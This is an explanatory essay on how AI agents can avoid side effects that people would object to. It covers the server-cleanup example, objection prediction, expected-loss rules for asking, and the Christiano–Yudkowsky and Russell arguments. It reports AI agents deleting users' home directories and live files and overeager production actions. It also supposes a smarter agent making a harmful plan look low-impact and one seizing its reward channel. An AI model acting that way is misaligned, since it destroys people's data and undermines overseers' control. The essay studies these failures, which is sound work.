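# Impact caution under uncertainty about which effects humans would object to

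## What it means for an AI to be cautious about effects people might mind

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Nearly every action has side effects, which are changes to things the task was not about. Most side effects bother nobody, but a few do serious harm, and the agent often can't reliably tell beforehand which ones will. Impact caution is the attempt to build agents that, despite this uncertainty, avoid changes people would mind without avoiding all change.

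For example, an administrator might tell an AI agent to free two terabytes by evening on a company's nearly full shared server. The disk holds caches, which are copies of data that programs keep for speed and can rebuild. It also holds several years of logs, a forgotten backup that a former employee made before a database migration, and a research team's large directory. Clearing the caches would slow a few programs down for a morning, but the backup may be the last copy of the company's old customer records. The agent sees only names, sizes, dates and owners, so it has to guess how much each deletion would matter.

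An earlier version of this example appears in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). An imagined software robot, told to bring disk use below 90%, does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

### What the instruction leaves out

The administrator specified an amount of space and a deadline but didn't mention the research team, assuming that nobody would delete a colleague's work to make room. Stating every such assumption is harder than it seems. People can't warn an agent about backups they have forgotten, and some of those with the most to lose had no part in the conversation. A file can also become important without changing, as old logs do when a lawyer asks for them.

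In their 2021 survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar concluded that designers cannot feasibly foresee every undesired effect and specify it in advance. This is partly because people use a system in many settings other than the one where developers tested it, and because preferences differ between individuals and cultures. One of their cases is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that was discovered only after the product reached Asia. They also distinguish observing a change from recognising that it is unwelcome. A robot may detect the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that anybody minds. Similarly, the server agent can predict that the backup will be gone but may not know that anybody would object.

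*Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's commentary on its rules for how its models should behave, says that the company expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This leaves open which side effects need controlling, and an agent has to work that out from something other than the instruction.

An objectionable effect is a side effect that the people concerned would call a problem if they understood it and were asked about it. Losing the old customer records can therefore be objectionable even if nobody ever notices. A manager's approval to delete a directory with a cryptic name doesn't make the loss acceptable if the manager didn't know what the directory held. The definition doesn't settle whose objection counts when colleagues sharing a server disagree. An agent's objection predictor is the part that estimates the probability of an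 objection to a given effect.

### Proceed, avoid or ask

When the agent reaches the backup and is unsure whether anyone would mind its deletion, it can delete it anyway. It can also free the space in a less efficient way, such as compressing the backup and moving it to cheaper storage, or leaving it alone and finding space elsewhere. Or it can ask a reviewer, a person who answers the agent's questions or checks its warnings.

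Weld and Etzioni worked out in some detail how an agent could avoid effects people might mind. Their planner, the component that assembles a sequence of actions, checks every effect of a proposed action against a set of protective rules. If deleting a document would break a rule that protects files without a tape copy, the planner can archive the document first or look for another way to free space. If no other way exists, the agent refuses the order, because these rules outrank commands. The planner has no option to ask, since the design assumes the agent has complete and correct information about the world.

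Designers added asking as an option once they gave up that assumption. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now has a mode that combines all three options. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Other actions go ahead, and when the classifier blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user.

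Each option has a downside if the agent has misjudged the effect. If it proceeds and people do mind, they lose the thing affected, and how bad that is depends largely on whether anyone can recover it. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clear up temporary files, and a test of the script's safeguards deleted his home directory. He had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from version-control records and session logs. A month later, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported a worse outcome, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. An agent clearing out a test folder followed links into a developer's live files. It removed about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to go and 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored history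 that might have restored them.

In both accidents, though, the agent was wrong about what its command would do, and an objection predictor cannot flag an effect that the agent doesn't foresee. Guillemot's agent had correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete, but then reused a variable name in the clean-up step. The other developer had explicitly said to leave the originals alone. Some entries in an internal incident log that Anthropic described on its engineering blog in March 2026 are closer to the failure at issue here. In one, a model deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction; in another, a model attempted a migration on a production database. Anthropic attributed these to overeagerness, meaning that a model took initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

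Needlessly avoiding an effect does less harm per item than causing one that people mind, but the harm recurs with every doubtful item. The agent might spend the night compressing and copying caches that programs would have rebuilt for free, and the company would then pay to store them. If the agent avoids too much, it fails at its task, and the disk fills up and the database stops accepting new orders. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose every route runs through puddles, so it cannot arrive without splashing somebody. One of their methods sets a limit in advance on how much worse the agent may do at its task to avoid side effects. They restrict that method to harms that are not safety-critical, because it still puts the task first. Avoiding one effect can also cause another. Copying the research team's files to an outside storage provider might breach a confidentiality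 agreement, which leaving them in place would not do.

An unnecessary question takes up the reviewer's time and makes the agent wait. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls approval of every file change and command a safe default, but notes that it keeps users from starting a large task and walking away. A less visible problem is that people may stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, which could mean either that nearly all of those actions were fine or that people had stopped reading. If they have stopped reading, they will say yes to the question about the backup too, and the agent will proceed with an approval that no one considered.

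When deciding whether to check with someone before acting, an agent has to consider how bad the effect could be as well as how likely people are to object. A 1% chance of objection is a poor reason to interrupt someone about a cache that rebuilds itself in an hour, but a very good reason to interrupt them about what may be the only copy of the customer records.

### Counting the mistakes

A flag is a warning that an effect may be objectionable, which leads the agent to avoid the effect or ask about it. Suppose the agent on the server considers 1,000 possible deletions, and people would object to 10 of them. The base rate, which is the share of all effects considered that are objectionable, is then 1%. Suppose the agent flags 50 deletions, including 8 of the 10 objectionable ones. The 2 objectionable deletions it doesn't flag are misses, or false negatives, and the forgotten backup could easily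 be one of them. The other 42 flags are false alarms, or false positives, because nobody would have minded those deletions. Precision is the share of flags that point to something objectionable, here 8 in 50, or 16%.

An agent can easily avoid false alarms by flagging nothing, or avoid misses by flagging all 1,000 deletions. Flagging them all lowers its precision to the base rate and saves the reviewer almost no work. Counting misses also gives each one the same weight, though one may mean a lost database and another only a mildly irritated colleague.

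A predictor that flags effects people might mind is calibrated if people object to about 1% of the effects to which it gives a 1% chance of objection, and likewise at other levels. An agent needs calibrated probabilities to judge whether a risk is large enough to justify asking first. If it estimates a one in ten thousand chance of objection for deletions that people object to one time in a hundred, it will proceed without asking far too often.

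However, calibration alone does not enable an agent to identify which effects people would mind. An agent that gave each of the 1,000 deletions a 1% chance of being a problem would be perfectly calibrated on this server. It would know roughly how many problems to expect, but it could not tell the backup from a cache.

### Big changes, bad changes and lists

An agent might be able to manage without knowing what people mind, by changing as little as possible. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky created on a website of explanatory articles, describes a hypothetical agent that would avoid disastrous side effects by trying to avoid large ones in general. This approach is appealing because "large" might be a fairly simple idea that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training, or that researchers could write down as a formula, which is the hope behind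 impact measures. "Bad" is harder to specify because it depends on what people care about, which is too complicated to describe briefly.

On the server, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people would object to it. Nobody minds if the AI deletes 600 gigabytes of cache, which is a big change in bytes. Deleting a file of a few kilobytes that holds the encryption key for the company's backups barely changes the disk's contents, but it makes all the backups unreadable. Measuring size by what people can no longer do afterwards works better for the key, but it doesn't obviously help with the good consequences of the task. Freeing two terabytes lets stalled jobs across the company run again, which is both a wide effect and the purpose of the task. Arbital makes the same point with an agent that paints cars pink. People should notice that their cars are pink, but the paint should not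 consist of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Judging the first consequence fine and the second terrible already draws on human values.

A more familiar approach is to write lists. A forbidden list names effects the agent must not cause and permits all others. Weld and Etzioni's protective rules are a carefully designed example. Each rule bars the agent only from adding new violations, so the agent need not repair existing ones, and no two rules can contradict each other. A separate, weaker set of rules covers things the agent should restore when it finishes, such as files it unpacked, and a direct command overrides these rules. But a rule protecting files without a tape copy does not protect a file that is on tape and that the research team needs in five minutes.

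A permitted list instead names what the agent may do, such as clearing certain cache directories, and rules out everything else. The difference matters most when an agent gains new abilities. If the server agent gets access to the settings that determine how long the company keeps its backups, a list of forbidden file deletions won't stop it from shortening that period to a day, but a permitted list will by default. For this reason, Arbital regards a list of dangerous things to leave alone as the more fragile of the two. Permitted lists also have weaknesses. The most obvious is that the named caches may not add up to two terabytes. An entry can also cover more than its author realised. In the accident that TechRadar reported, permission to clear the test folder would have covered the clean-up that ran on into the live files.

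Nobody in the dispute over low impact proposes relying on a handwritten list of effects to avoid. In comments preserved with the copy of *Low impact* on the discussion site LessWrong, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the explicit list a straw alternative. He suggested an agent that predicts which changes people would call problematic and, where its predictions are poor, behaves appropriately given its uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant a literal list. He worried about teaching an agent the whole category of things to avoid, and he expected any check strong enough to catch the disasters to overwhelm its reviewers with false positives.

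They disagree about whether an agent that is cautious because it is unsure what people would object to can approximate the behaviour people want, treating the backup much as it would if it knew what the backup was. They also disagree about whether such caution stays usable when the agent's predictions are poor and the backup is one of thousands of doubtful items waiting for the same few reviewers.

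## The case for predicting objections and acting on the uncertainty

In his comments on Arbital's page about low impact, Christiano proposed an agent that predicts whether people would say that changing a given variable is a problem. If it expects a person to say yes, it leaves that variable alone. A variable here is any feature of the world that could be different, such as whether a file exists or who can open it.

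The surviving copies of the exchange omit the commenters' names, but there is good evidence that Christiano made the argument and Yudkowsky replied. Christiano signed several comments under Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), a list of research problems on the same website. In one of them he makes the same argument, saying he would like a person to reject plans with huge side effects so that the agent learns to avoid big side effects. On the low-impact page, the person replying mentions editing the page to clarify it, and Yudkowsky had created that page.

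### What the agent has to learn

Under this proposal, the agent only needs enough information to predict what people would object to, so nobody has to write a rule about last copies or colleagues' work. On the server, that information might include the company's retention policy and a few old complaints about deleted data. The agent might work out from these that somebody would object to losing a database backup, even though no rule mentions backups.

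Instructions are part of the information an AI can use to predict objections. In Christiano's example, a user asks an AI to paint all cars pink, and the AI treats the request as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. The user would consider both how well a step gets cars painted and its side effects. An essay on Arbital, *Approval directed agents*, presents the general design as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. An agent called Arthur chooses each action by estimating how a person called Hugh would rate it. Arthur needs no separate mechanism for caution about side effects, because Hugh would rate an action poorly if it destroyed customer records.

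Predicting people's answers takes much less effort than collecting them, but the predictions may differ from what a person would really say. Yudkowsky (2015) discussed the claim that a system that predicts a person's answers can fail catastrophically only if its predictions are inaccurate or if a version that really asked would fail too. He accepted this "so long as nothing goes wrong", but worried, among other things, that a person who has answered the last 99 questions may answer the next one differently from a person who never saw them. For example, an administrator who had approved 99 deletions one by one might have noticed that the agent was working through a former employee's files, while someone who saw only the hundredth request would have no reason to suspect it.

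What people say when asked can also differ from what they would say if they understood the effect. An agent that correctly predicts a manager's uninformed approval will act on it. The proposal therefore needs people whose judgement is worth predicting, or a way to improve that judgement before the agent learns from it.

Christiano pointed out that an agent that is bad at predicting objections may end up with many variables that it thinks people might mind. He suggested that behaving appropriately given this uncertainty could recover the desired behaviour. For example, an agent that can't tell the backup from a cache, and whose probabilities reflect this, has some reason to be careful with both.

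### From big changes to important ones

Christiano granted for the sake of argument that "big" is easier to learn than "bad", but drew a different conclusion from this than supporters of impact measures do. Suppose an agent is learning to predict when people consider a change problematic, and it can learn the simple idea of a big change but not the more complicated idea of an important one. It can then use size as evidence that a change might be important.

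Suppose that 1% of big changes are important. An agent could give every big change a 1% chance of being important. Christiano argued that a reasonable learner that is smart enough to learn what a big change is will predict importance at least that well. If its predictions are used appropriately, it should therefore behave at least as well as an agent that designers first taught an impact measure and then set to avoid or flag high-impact effects.

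Designers who make an agent flag every big change presumably think big changes are more likely than others to matter. An agent that has learned how much more likely they are to matter can flag the same changes for the same reason. If it also notices something the designers left out, such as that people rarely care about big caches, it can do better than their rule.

Christiano's argument implies only that the learner should do no worse than the impact measure, so the learner may still do badly. A learner that knows about nothing except size in bytes would overlook the small encryption-key file, just as an impact measure that counts bytes would.

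He thought it much more promising for an agent to learn an impact measure implicitly, as one input to its predictions about importance, than for researchers to write one by hand. Learning had a better track record and was easy to combine with existing and foreseeable systems, while the handwritten approach seemed to require big changes to how AI systems are built. He also doubted that low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition, since Yudkowsky's own page listed so many difficulties with finding one.

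In his comments on Yudkowsky's list of problems, Christiano said he might endorse something like Yudkowsky's approach at a later stage. Researchers would first set everything up as a learning problem, then find out which parts were especially difficult and important, and perhaps write solutions to those by hand. Starting with handwritten solutions seemed weird to him. He regarded the difficulty of each part as an empirical question, and he expected later researchers to have more powerful learning systems to try on the remaining problems.

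### When to proceed, avoid or ask

Christiano doesn't explain in his comments what behaving appropriately would involve, but one candidate comes from elementary decision theory. For each option, the agent multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected loss. It then picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a folder of processed results on the server that a colleague would need about two working days, or 1,000 minutes, to recreate. Let p be the probability that people would object to the deletion, and C the harm if the agent deletes the folder and they do object. Let d be the loss from a detour, such as compressing the folder and moving it elsewhere, and q the loss from asking somebody. If the agent proceeds, its expected loss is pC. If it takes the detour, it loses d for certain.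 If it asks, it always loses q, and with probability p the person objects and it must also take the detour, so its expected loss is q + pd.

Suppose the chance of objection is 1%, the detour takes 5 minutes and asking takes 1 minute. The expected loss is then 10 minutes if the agent proceeds, 5 if it takes the detour and 1.05 if it asks, so it asks. The table compares this folder with a cache that takes two minutes to rebuild and with a folder that people would almost certainly object to losing.

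| Item | Chance of objection (p) | Harm (C) | Proceed (pC) | Avoid (d) | Ask (q + pd) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed results | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 1.05 | Ask |
| Small cache | 1% | 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 1.05 | Proceed |
| Folder in daily use | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 5 | 5.5 | Avoid |

The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of p to choose well. For a folder worth 1,000 minutes, asking is better than proceeding if p is above q/(C − d), which is about 0.1%, and better than avoiding if p is below 1 − q/d, which is 80%. An agent that can't tell whether p is 0.5% or 50% should therefore ask. This is probably the best support for Christiano's claim about poor predictors, because over most of the range of p, a bad estimate leads to the same action as a good one.

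This tolerance depends on questions being quick. If a question took 5 minutes, as long as the detour, the agent would never have a reason to ask. It would delete anything with less than a 0.5% chance of objection and take the detour for everything else, including the processed results.

The rule also assumes that people answer correctly, that the detour harms nobody, and that each question is equally burdensome, however many the agent has already asked. Yudkowsky disputed the last assumption because people can check only so much. That assumption matters most when the possible harm is very large. If C were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, asking would be worthwhile at a probability of about one in a million, and an agent that can't rule out harm with that much confidence would ask about nearly everything.

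### What the learner has to get right

We can use this rule to check when a learner does at least as well as an impact measure. Suppose the 1,000 deletions from the earlier example, 10 of them objectionable, are all big and carry the same time losses as the processed results. An agent with an impact measure that asks about every big deletion loses 1,050 minutes: 1,000 on questions and 50 on the 10 detours that follow. A learner that gives each deletion a 1% chance of objection also asks about all of them and loses the same amount. If it also learns that 600 of the deletions are caches that nobody minds losing, it can delete those and ask about the other 400, losing only 450 minutes.

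More generally, a learner that divides big changes into smaller groups and knows the true rate of objection in each can't do worse on average than an agent that treats them all alike, because it could always handle every group the way the other agent does. But its probabilities must be calibrated, which is a stronger condition than being accurate on average.

Suppose a learner recognises 5 of the 10 objectionable deletions, and gives these a 100% chance of objection and everything else 0%. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. This learner scores 0.005, while one that gives everything 1% scores 0.0099. The first learner is more accurate but does far more damage. It takes a detour around the 5 deletions it recognised and makes the 5 it missed without asking, for a total loss of 5,025 minutes. If it had given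 the remaining 995 deletions their true rate of about 0.5%, it would have asked about each of them and lost 1,045 minutes.

So "at least as well" has to be judged by the decisions the predictions lead to, which here depend heavily on small probabilities. The difference between predicting 0% and 0.5% hardly affects average accuracy, but it determines whether the agent deletes the folder without asking. Training that rewards only the number of correct yes-or-no guesses does even less to teach this difference, since always answering "no objection" would be correct in 99% of cases.

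The learner also has to use the concept of size in its predictions, which it may not do even if it can grasp the concept. Suppose we add 99,000 small changes to the 1,000 big ones, and people would object to 10 of the small ones too. A learner that ignored size could give all 100,000 changes a 0.02% chance of objection and be perfectly calibrated. The expected loss from proceeding would be 0.2 minutes per change, much less than the time a question takes, so the agent would make every change without asking. A learner that used size would at least ask about the big changes.

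Finally, good probabilities are of little use to an agent that acts on them badly. If an agent goes ahead whenever an objection is less likely than not, it will delete the processed results when the probability of an objection is 1%, even if that estimate is accurate. Christiano's condition that people use the learner appropriately covers this, but somebody still has to choose the costs. If the designers set C too low because they have forgotten what old backups are worth, the agent will follow the rule correctly and still delete the backup.

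### The burrito exchange

Christiano made a similar argument in March 2016 about what Yudkowsky called conservative concepts, which are fairly simple but cover as little as possible. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a learner sees that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" would fit these examples, but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative because it stays closer to them.

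In the practical case, an AI sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a sixth burrito. Its concept of a burrito must be broad enough to allow one that isn't molecularly identical to the others, but narrow enough to exclude one containing botulinum toxin, a deadly poison, which might look just like the rest. The designers could show the AI a poisoned burrito labeled as a bad example, but then they would have to think of every poison. Yudkowsky hoped that a conservative learner would stay close enough to ordinary burritos that the designers wouldn't need to do this.

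Christiano thought it more natural to work with a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The AI would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing under one definition. An object that scores extremely well on one interpretation but fails on several others would be a bad choice. Acting on uncertainty about objections is the same idea. Christiano acknowledged that his approach, like Yudkowsky's, needs a good distribution to start from.

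Christiano (2016) then distinguished two goals researchers might have. One is for the AI to extend the concept of a burrito from its examples to new cases as people intended, which he felt hopeless about. The other is to define a burrito as whatever a process that people can actually run would identify as one, given enough time. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about what the process would conclude.

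Christiano argued that, under that definition, designers don't need to build in conservatism. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, any agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by making things that fit it. So if the concept is easy to learn, the learner should behave well without special help. The argument about big changes has the same form. In both, the learner can learn a simple idea that would lead to good behaviour, and Christiano takes this as a reason to expect it to do at least as well as if it used that idea.

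Christiano saw some room for work on avoiding mistakes, including on a problem Yudkowsky listed separately. If a system's training pictures show camouflaged tanks only on sunny days and empty forests only on cloudy ones, the data don't show whether it is supposed to detect tanks or sunshine. Taylor (2016) lists this problem among eight research topics and asks how to train systems to detect and report cases that their training data leave highly underdetermined. Christiano thought such techniques could help, though he would have framed the problem differently.

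Yudkowsky was mostly puzzled in his reply. He thought it much simpler to generalise cautiously from sample burritos than to define an ideal criterion, which would probably have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. The closest he could get to Christiano's view was the claim that predicting a top professional's moves in the board game Go is easier than producing moves of the same quality. He thought this clearly false, so he assumed he had misunderstood. He also asked whether Christiano was imagining an inviolable machine for rating burritos, since an agent might otherwise seize control of its reward channel or use a poison that the machine's builders didn't know about.

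Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the judge, the process that evaluates burritos, needs to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but if the judge only has to be modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos, the problem is much less scary. The judge might need to evaluate only 1% of burritos, so it could use 50 times as many resources on each one as the producer did. Evaluation would then use half as many resources in total as production.

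The same arithmetic could apply to the server. A company can't spend an hour investigating every file, but it could thoroughly investigate one proposed deletion in a hundred, tracing who made the file and checking whether another copy exists. The agent could then learn to predict what such an investigation would find. These findings would be better to learn from than a busy administrator's first reaction, and would narrow the gap between what people say and what they would say if they understood.

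However, checking 1% of cases does little to stop a particular mistake. A poisoned burrito has a 99% chance of reaching the table unchecked, and the backup has the same chance of disappearing before anyone checks. The checks help by improving what the agent has learned by the time it reaches the backup, so its predictions still have to be right in the 99% of cases that nobody checks.

Yudkowsky's question about unknown poisons also remains open, because a judge with 50 times the resources may still not know what to look for. Christiano thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain. He didn't think researchers could just ask the judge to evaluate the burrito. He expected that they could find some strategy that let the judge win, and he called this the biggest open problem for his approach. He also didn't treat side effects as a solved problem. *Concrete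 Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote with Amodei, Olah and colleagues in June 2016, lists avoiding them as one of five practical research problems.

### Two ways the argument could fail

In his comment on low impact, Christiano tried to identify what might worry Yudkowsky, and named two ways a learned impact measure could turn out worse than a handwritten one. He also acknowledged that they might not disagree about the finished agent at all. Even people who want an agent to learn its own impact measure have reason to consider which measure it might learn and how well that measure would carry over to new situations.

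People may be able to specify an impact measure much more effectively than an agent can learn one. A measure that researchers write down directly might keep working in radically different circumstances where a learned one would not. For example, an agent trained on file deletions might learn to judge the size of a change in gigabytes. That would not help it judge a change to the backup-retention settings, where changing a single number could destroy years of records. A well-written formula based on lost options might still register the loss.

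The other possibility is that the agent could learn a good impact measure and predict objections well by using it conservatively, but adopts a different strategy. Training favours whatever earns the most reward in the training environment, and another strategy might earn more there but generalise worse. For example, the server agent might learn that people object almost only to losing files that somebody has opened in the past month. If every important file in its training was in regular use, this would predict objections better than size does. But nobody has opened the forgotten backup for years. The agent might estimate a 0.01% chance that anyone would object to losing it, and under the rule it would then proceed for anything it values at 1,000 minutes.

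Christiano mainly had in mind a change of circumstances in which the agent itself changes, from a weak one that proposes dumb plans to a smarter one that proposes cleverer plans. He noted that the smarter agent might use some of its cleverness to make a plan look low-impact. A weak agent that wants the space the backup takes up will openly propose deleting it. A smarter one might propose a small correction to the retention settings, after which the backup expires on schedule.

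## When uncertainty about preferences makes an agent cautious

Christiano's proposal relies on an agent that behaves appropriately given its uncertainty, but an agent can be uncertain and still act without caution. In *Human Compatible* (2019), UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell tries to explain why not knowing what people want should make a machine cautious. He starts from three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it doesn't know at first what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. He expects such a machine to avoid, as far as it can, changing things whose value it doesn't know.

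### Coffee, all other things being equal

In Russell's example, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot Robbie for coffee, but the station has none. Robbie treats the order as a goal to achieve at all costs, so it travels two hundred miles to the nearest town and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee.

Russell would instead have Robbie treat the order as information. It might convey, for example, that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, all else being equal. If Robbie can get coffee without changing anything else, it should do so, even if it doesn't know what Harriet thinks about the rest of the world. In a set of slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), Russell notes that uncertainty about other features doesn't matter as long as the robot leaves them unchanged. His later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*,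 calls the resulting behaviour "minimally invasive" and adds that even a robot that knows nothing about human preferences will do things that widen people's options. Freeing disk space would presumably be one such action.

The condition is very strict, though. Russell points out that Robbie can't even pay for the coffee under "all other things being equal", since it may not know how Harriet weighs coffee against money. On the company server from the earlier sections, every way of freeing two terabytes deletes or moves something. The argument shows that a plan without side effects is safe, but it doesn't help the agent choose when every plan has some.

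Russell also draws an inference from the fact that Harriet gave the order. She presumably thinks there is coffee nearby at a price she would pay, so if the nearest cup costs twenty-two dollars, Robbie might reasonably tell her before buying it. Similarly, an administrator who wants two terabytes freed by evening probably believes the disk holds that much unneeded data. If the caches come to only 800 gigabytes, this belief was probably wrong, and the agent has a reason to say so before it starts deleting logs.

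### Why the average ignores the doubt

Suppose the agent has two ways to free the same amount of space. The quicker one saves a minute but also deletes an old address list. Staff may still be posting letters to dead addresses on the list, in which case deleting it would save the company 50 minutes. Or somebody may need the list and would spend 50 minutes rebuilding it. If the agent thinks these equally likely, the expected value of deleting the list is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 0. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore takes the quicker route to save a minute, and would do so even if the stakes were 50,000 minutes either way.

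In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions step by step, an agent behaves the same way if you replace its whole distribution over reward functions with the average of that distribution. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a well-known fact. Russell accepts it too, but adds that it holds only if the agent can't learn anything more about what people want.

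Uncertainty about preferences produces the caution Russell expects only if the agent also believes that changes tend to be bad, has an objective that gives losses extra weight, or can find out before acting whether people would object.

### Why an unplanned change might be bad on average

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, suggested the first of these. The agent would be uncertain about its reward function, and its prior, the probabilities it starts with, would make random changes more likely to be bad than good. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that deleting the address list will lose 50 minutes and a 40% chance that it will save 50, the expected value is −10 minutes. The agent will then accept a detour of up to ten minutes to leave the list alone. The prior can also make the agent cautious by making the possible losses larger than the possible gains. With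 equal chances of losing 100 minutes and gaining 50, the expected value is −25 minutes.

An agent with this prior still maximises an average and is risk-neutral. The expected-loss rule in the previous section was pessimistic in the same way, because it counted the harm if people objected to a side effect but not the benefit if they welcomed it.

Designers could simply choose such a prior, but there is also an argument that it is accurate. Russell says in his slides that leaving things alone is usually good because people acting on their preferences have produced roughly the current state of the world. If people have already arranged something to suit themselves, most ways of disturbing it will make it worse.

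Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. She has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares about the vase, and that the vase was certain to survive if she does but had only a 20% chance if she doesn't. Finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 83%. The carpets would look the same whether or not she minded people walking on them, so the robot learns little about that preference.

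The algorithm does this for every past that could have led to the present. Let θ stand for a possible set of preferences and s₀ for the state in which the robot finds the room. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely:

P(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over all possible pasts ending in s₀, of P(past | θ)

Shah and colleagues calculate these probabilities by assuming that people act almost at random when little depends on their choice and nearly always choose well when a lot does. The robot then adds the preferences it has inferred to the reward for its task. The table compares its performance in small grid worlds with that of three other robots: one that followed the task reward alone, one that was also penalized for any change, and one that was also penalized for making states of the world harder to reach.

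| Test | Desired behaviour | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Walk around it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Don't step on it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple trees, no stated task | Pick the apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, reward mentions this | Keep it running | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
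| Train needs batteries, reward omits this | Keep it running | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Walk around it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery tests, both penalties treated using up a battery as a side effect to avoid. The robot that inferred preferences concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was missing and the train was running.

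A general prior against change has the same weakness as those penalties. If freeing space on the server restarts 3,000 stalled jobs, and the agent assigns every unfamiliar change an expected value of −1 minute, it will count the restarted jobs as a loss of 3,000 minutes. The agent can avoid this by inferring specific preferences, provided the present state contains evidence about them.

In the distant vase example, the robot smashed a vase that was off Alice's route. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot couldn't infer her preference from finding it intact. In this case, the robot knew where Alice had started. If it had been unsure, it would have considered pasts in which she might have broken the vase.

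The forgotten backup is a similar case. Suppose the administrator clears out the disk every year and deletes each unwanted directory half the time. An unwanted directory would have only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five clear-outs, so if a directory has survived that many, that is good evidence that somebody wants it. But if nobody has ever cleared out the disk, every file survives, wanted or not. A nearly full disk suggests years of neglect more than an arrangement that suits people, and the argument for a pessimistic prior is weakest in that case.

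Shah and colleagues gave their robots hand-coded features and full knowledge of how the environment worked, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. Given a single state of a simulated robot, the algorithm could reproduce the skill that had led to that state. This took the method well beyond grid worlds, but reproducing a skill doesn't show that a robot would avoid side effects such as breaking a vase.

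### Treating the stated reward as evidence

People also reveal what they want when they write instructions, including by what they leave out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, also called Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and keeps the robot off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward gives no meaningful value. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

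They proposed that the robot treat the reward Alice wrote for a particular environment as evidence of what she wants. Their central assumption is that the more a designer truly likes the behaviour a reward produces in the training environment, the more likely she is to choose it. The reward may not produce good behaviour in other environments.

Suppose a route's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. Alice wrote down the weights w̃, and the robot wants to know how probable it is that her true weights are w:

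P(w | w̃, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the robot's prior, and φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes the robot takes in training when it follows Alice's stated reward. The product w·φ̃ measures how good those routes would be if w were right. β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards, so a higher β makes her choice stronger evidence. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. A candidate w therefore gains probability only if her choice was better than the alternatives when judged by w.

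For example, suppose Alice could have written one of two rewards. The robot's training route crosses one grass cell under the first reward and five under the second, and the routes are otherwise equally good. The robot thinks each grass cell it crosses is equally likely to be worth −1 or 0 points to Alice, and β is 1. Alice writes the first reward. She would do so 98% of the time if she dislikes the robot crossing grass and 50% of the time if she doesn't mind, so the probability that she dislikes it rises from 50% to 66%.

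The training environment has no lava, so neither route crosses any. A true lava weight of −100 therefore predicts Alice's choice as well as a weight of zero does. The robot learns something about grass but nothing about lava, as we would want.

### Planning for the worst

Maximising the average score would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible weights and choose the route whose worst score across the sample was highest. If any of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, the robot will take a moderate detour to avoid it.

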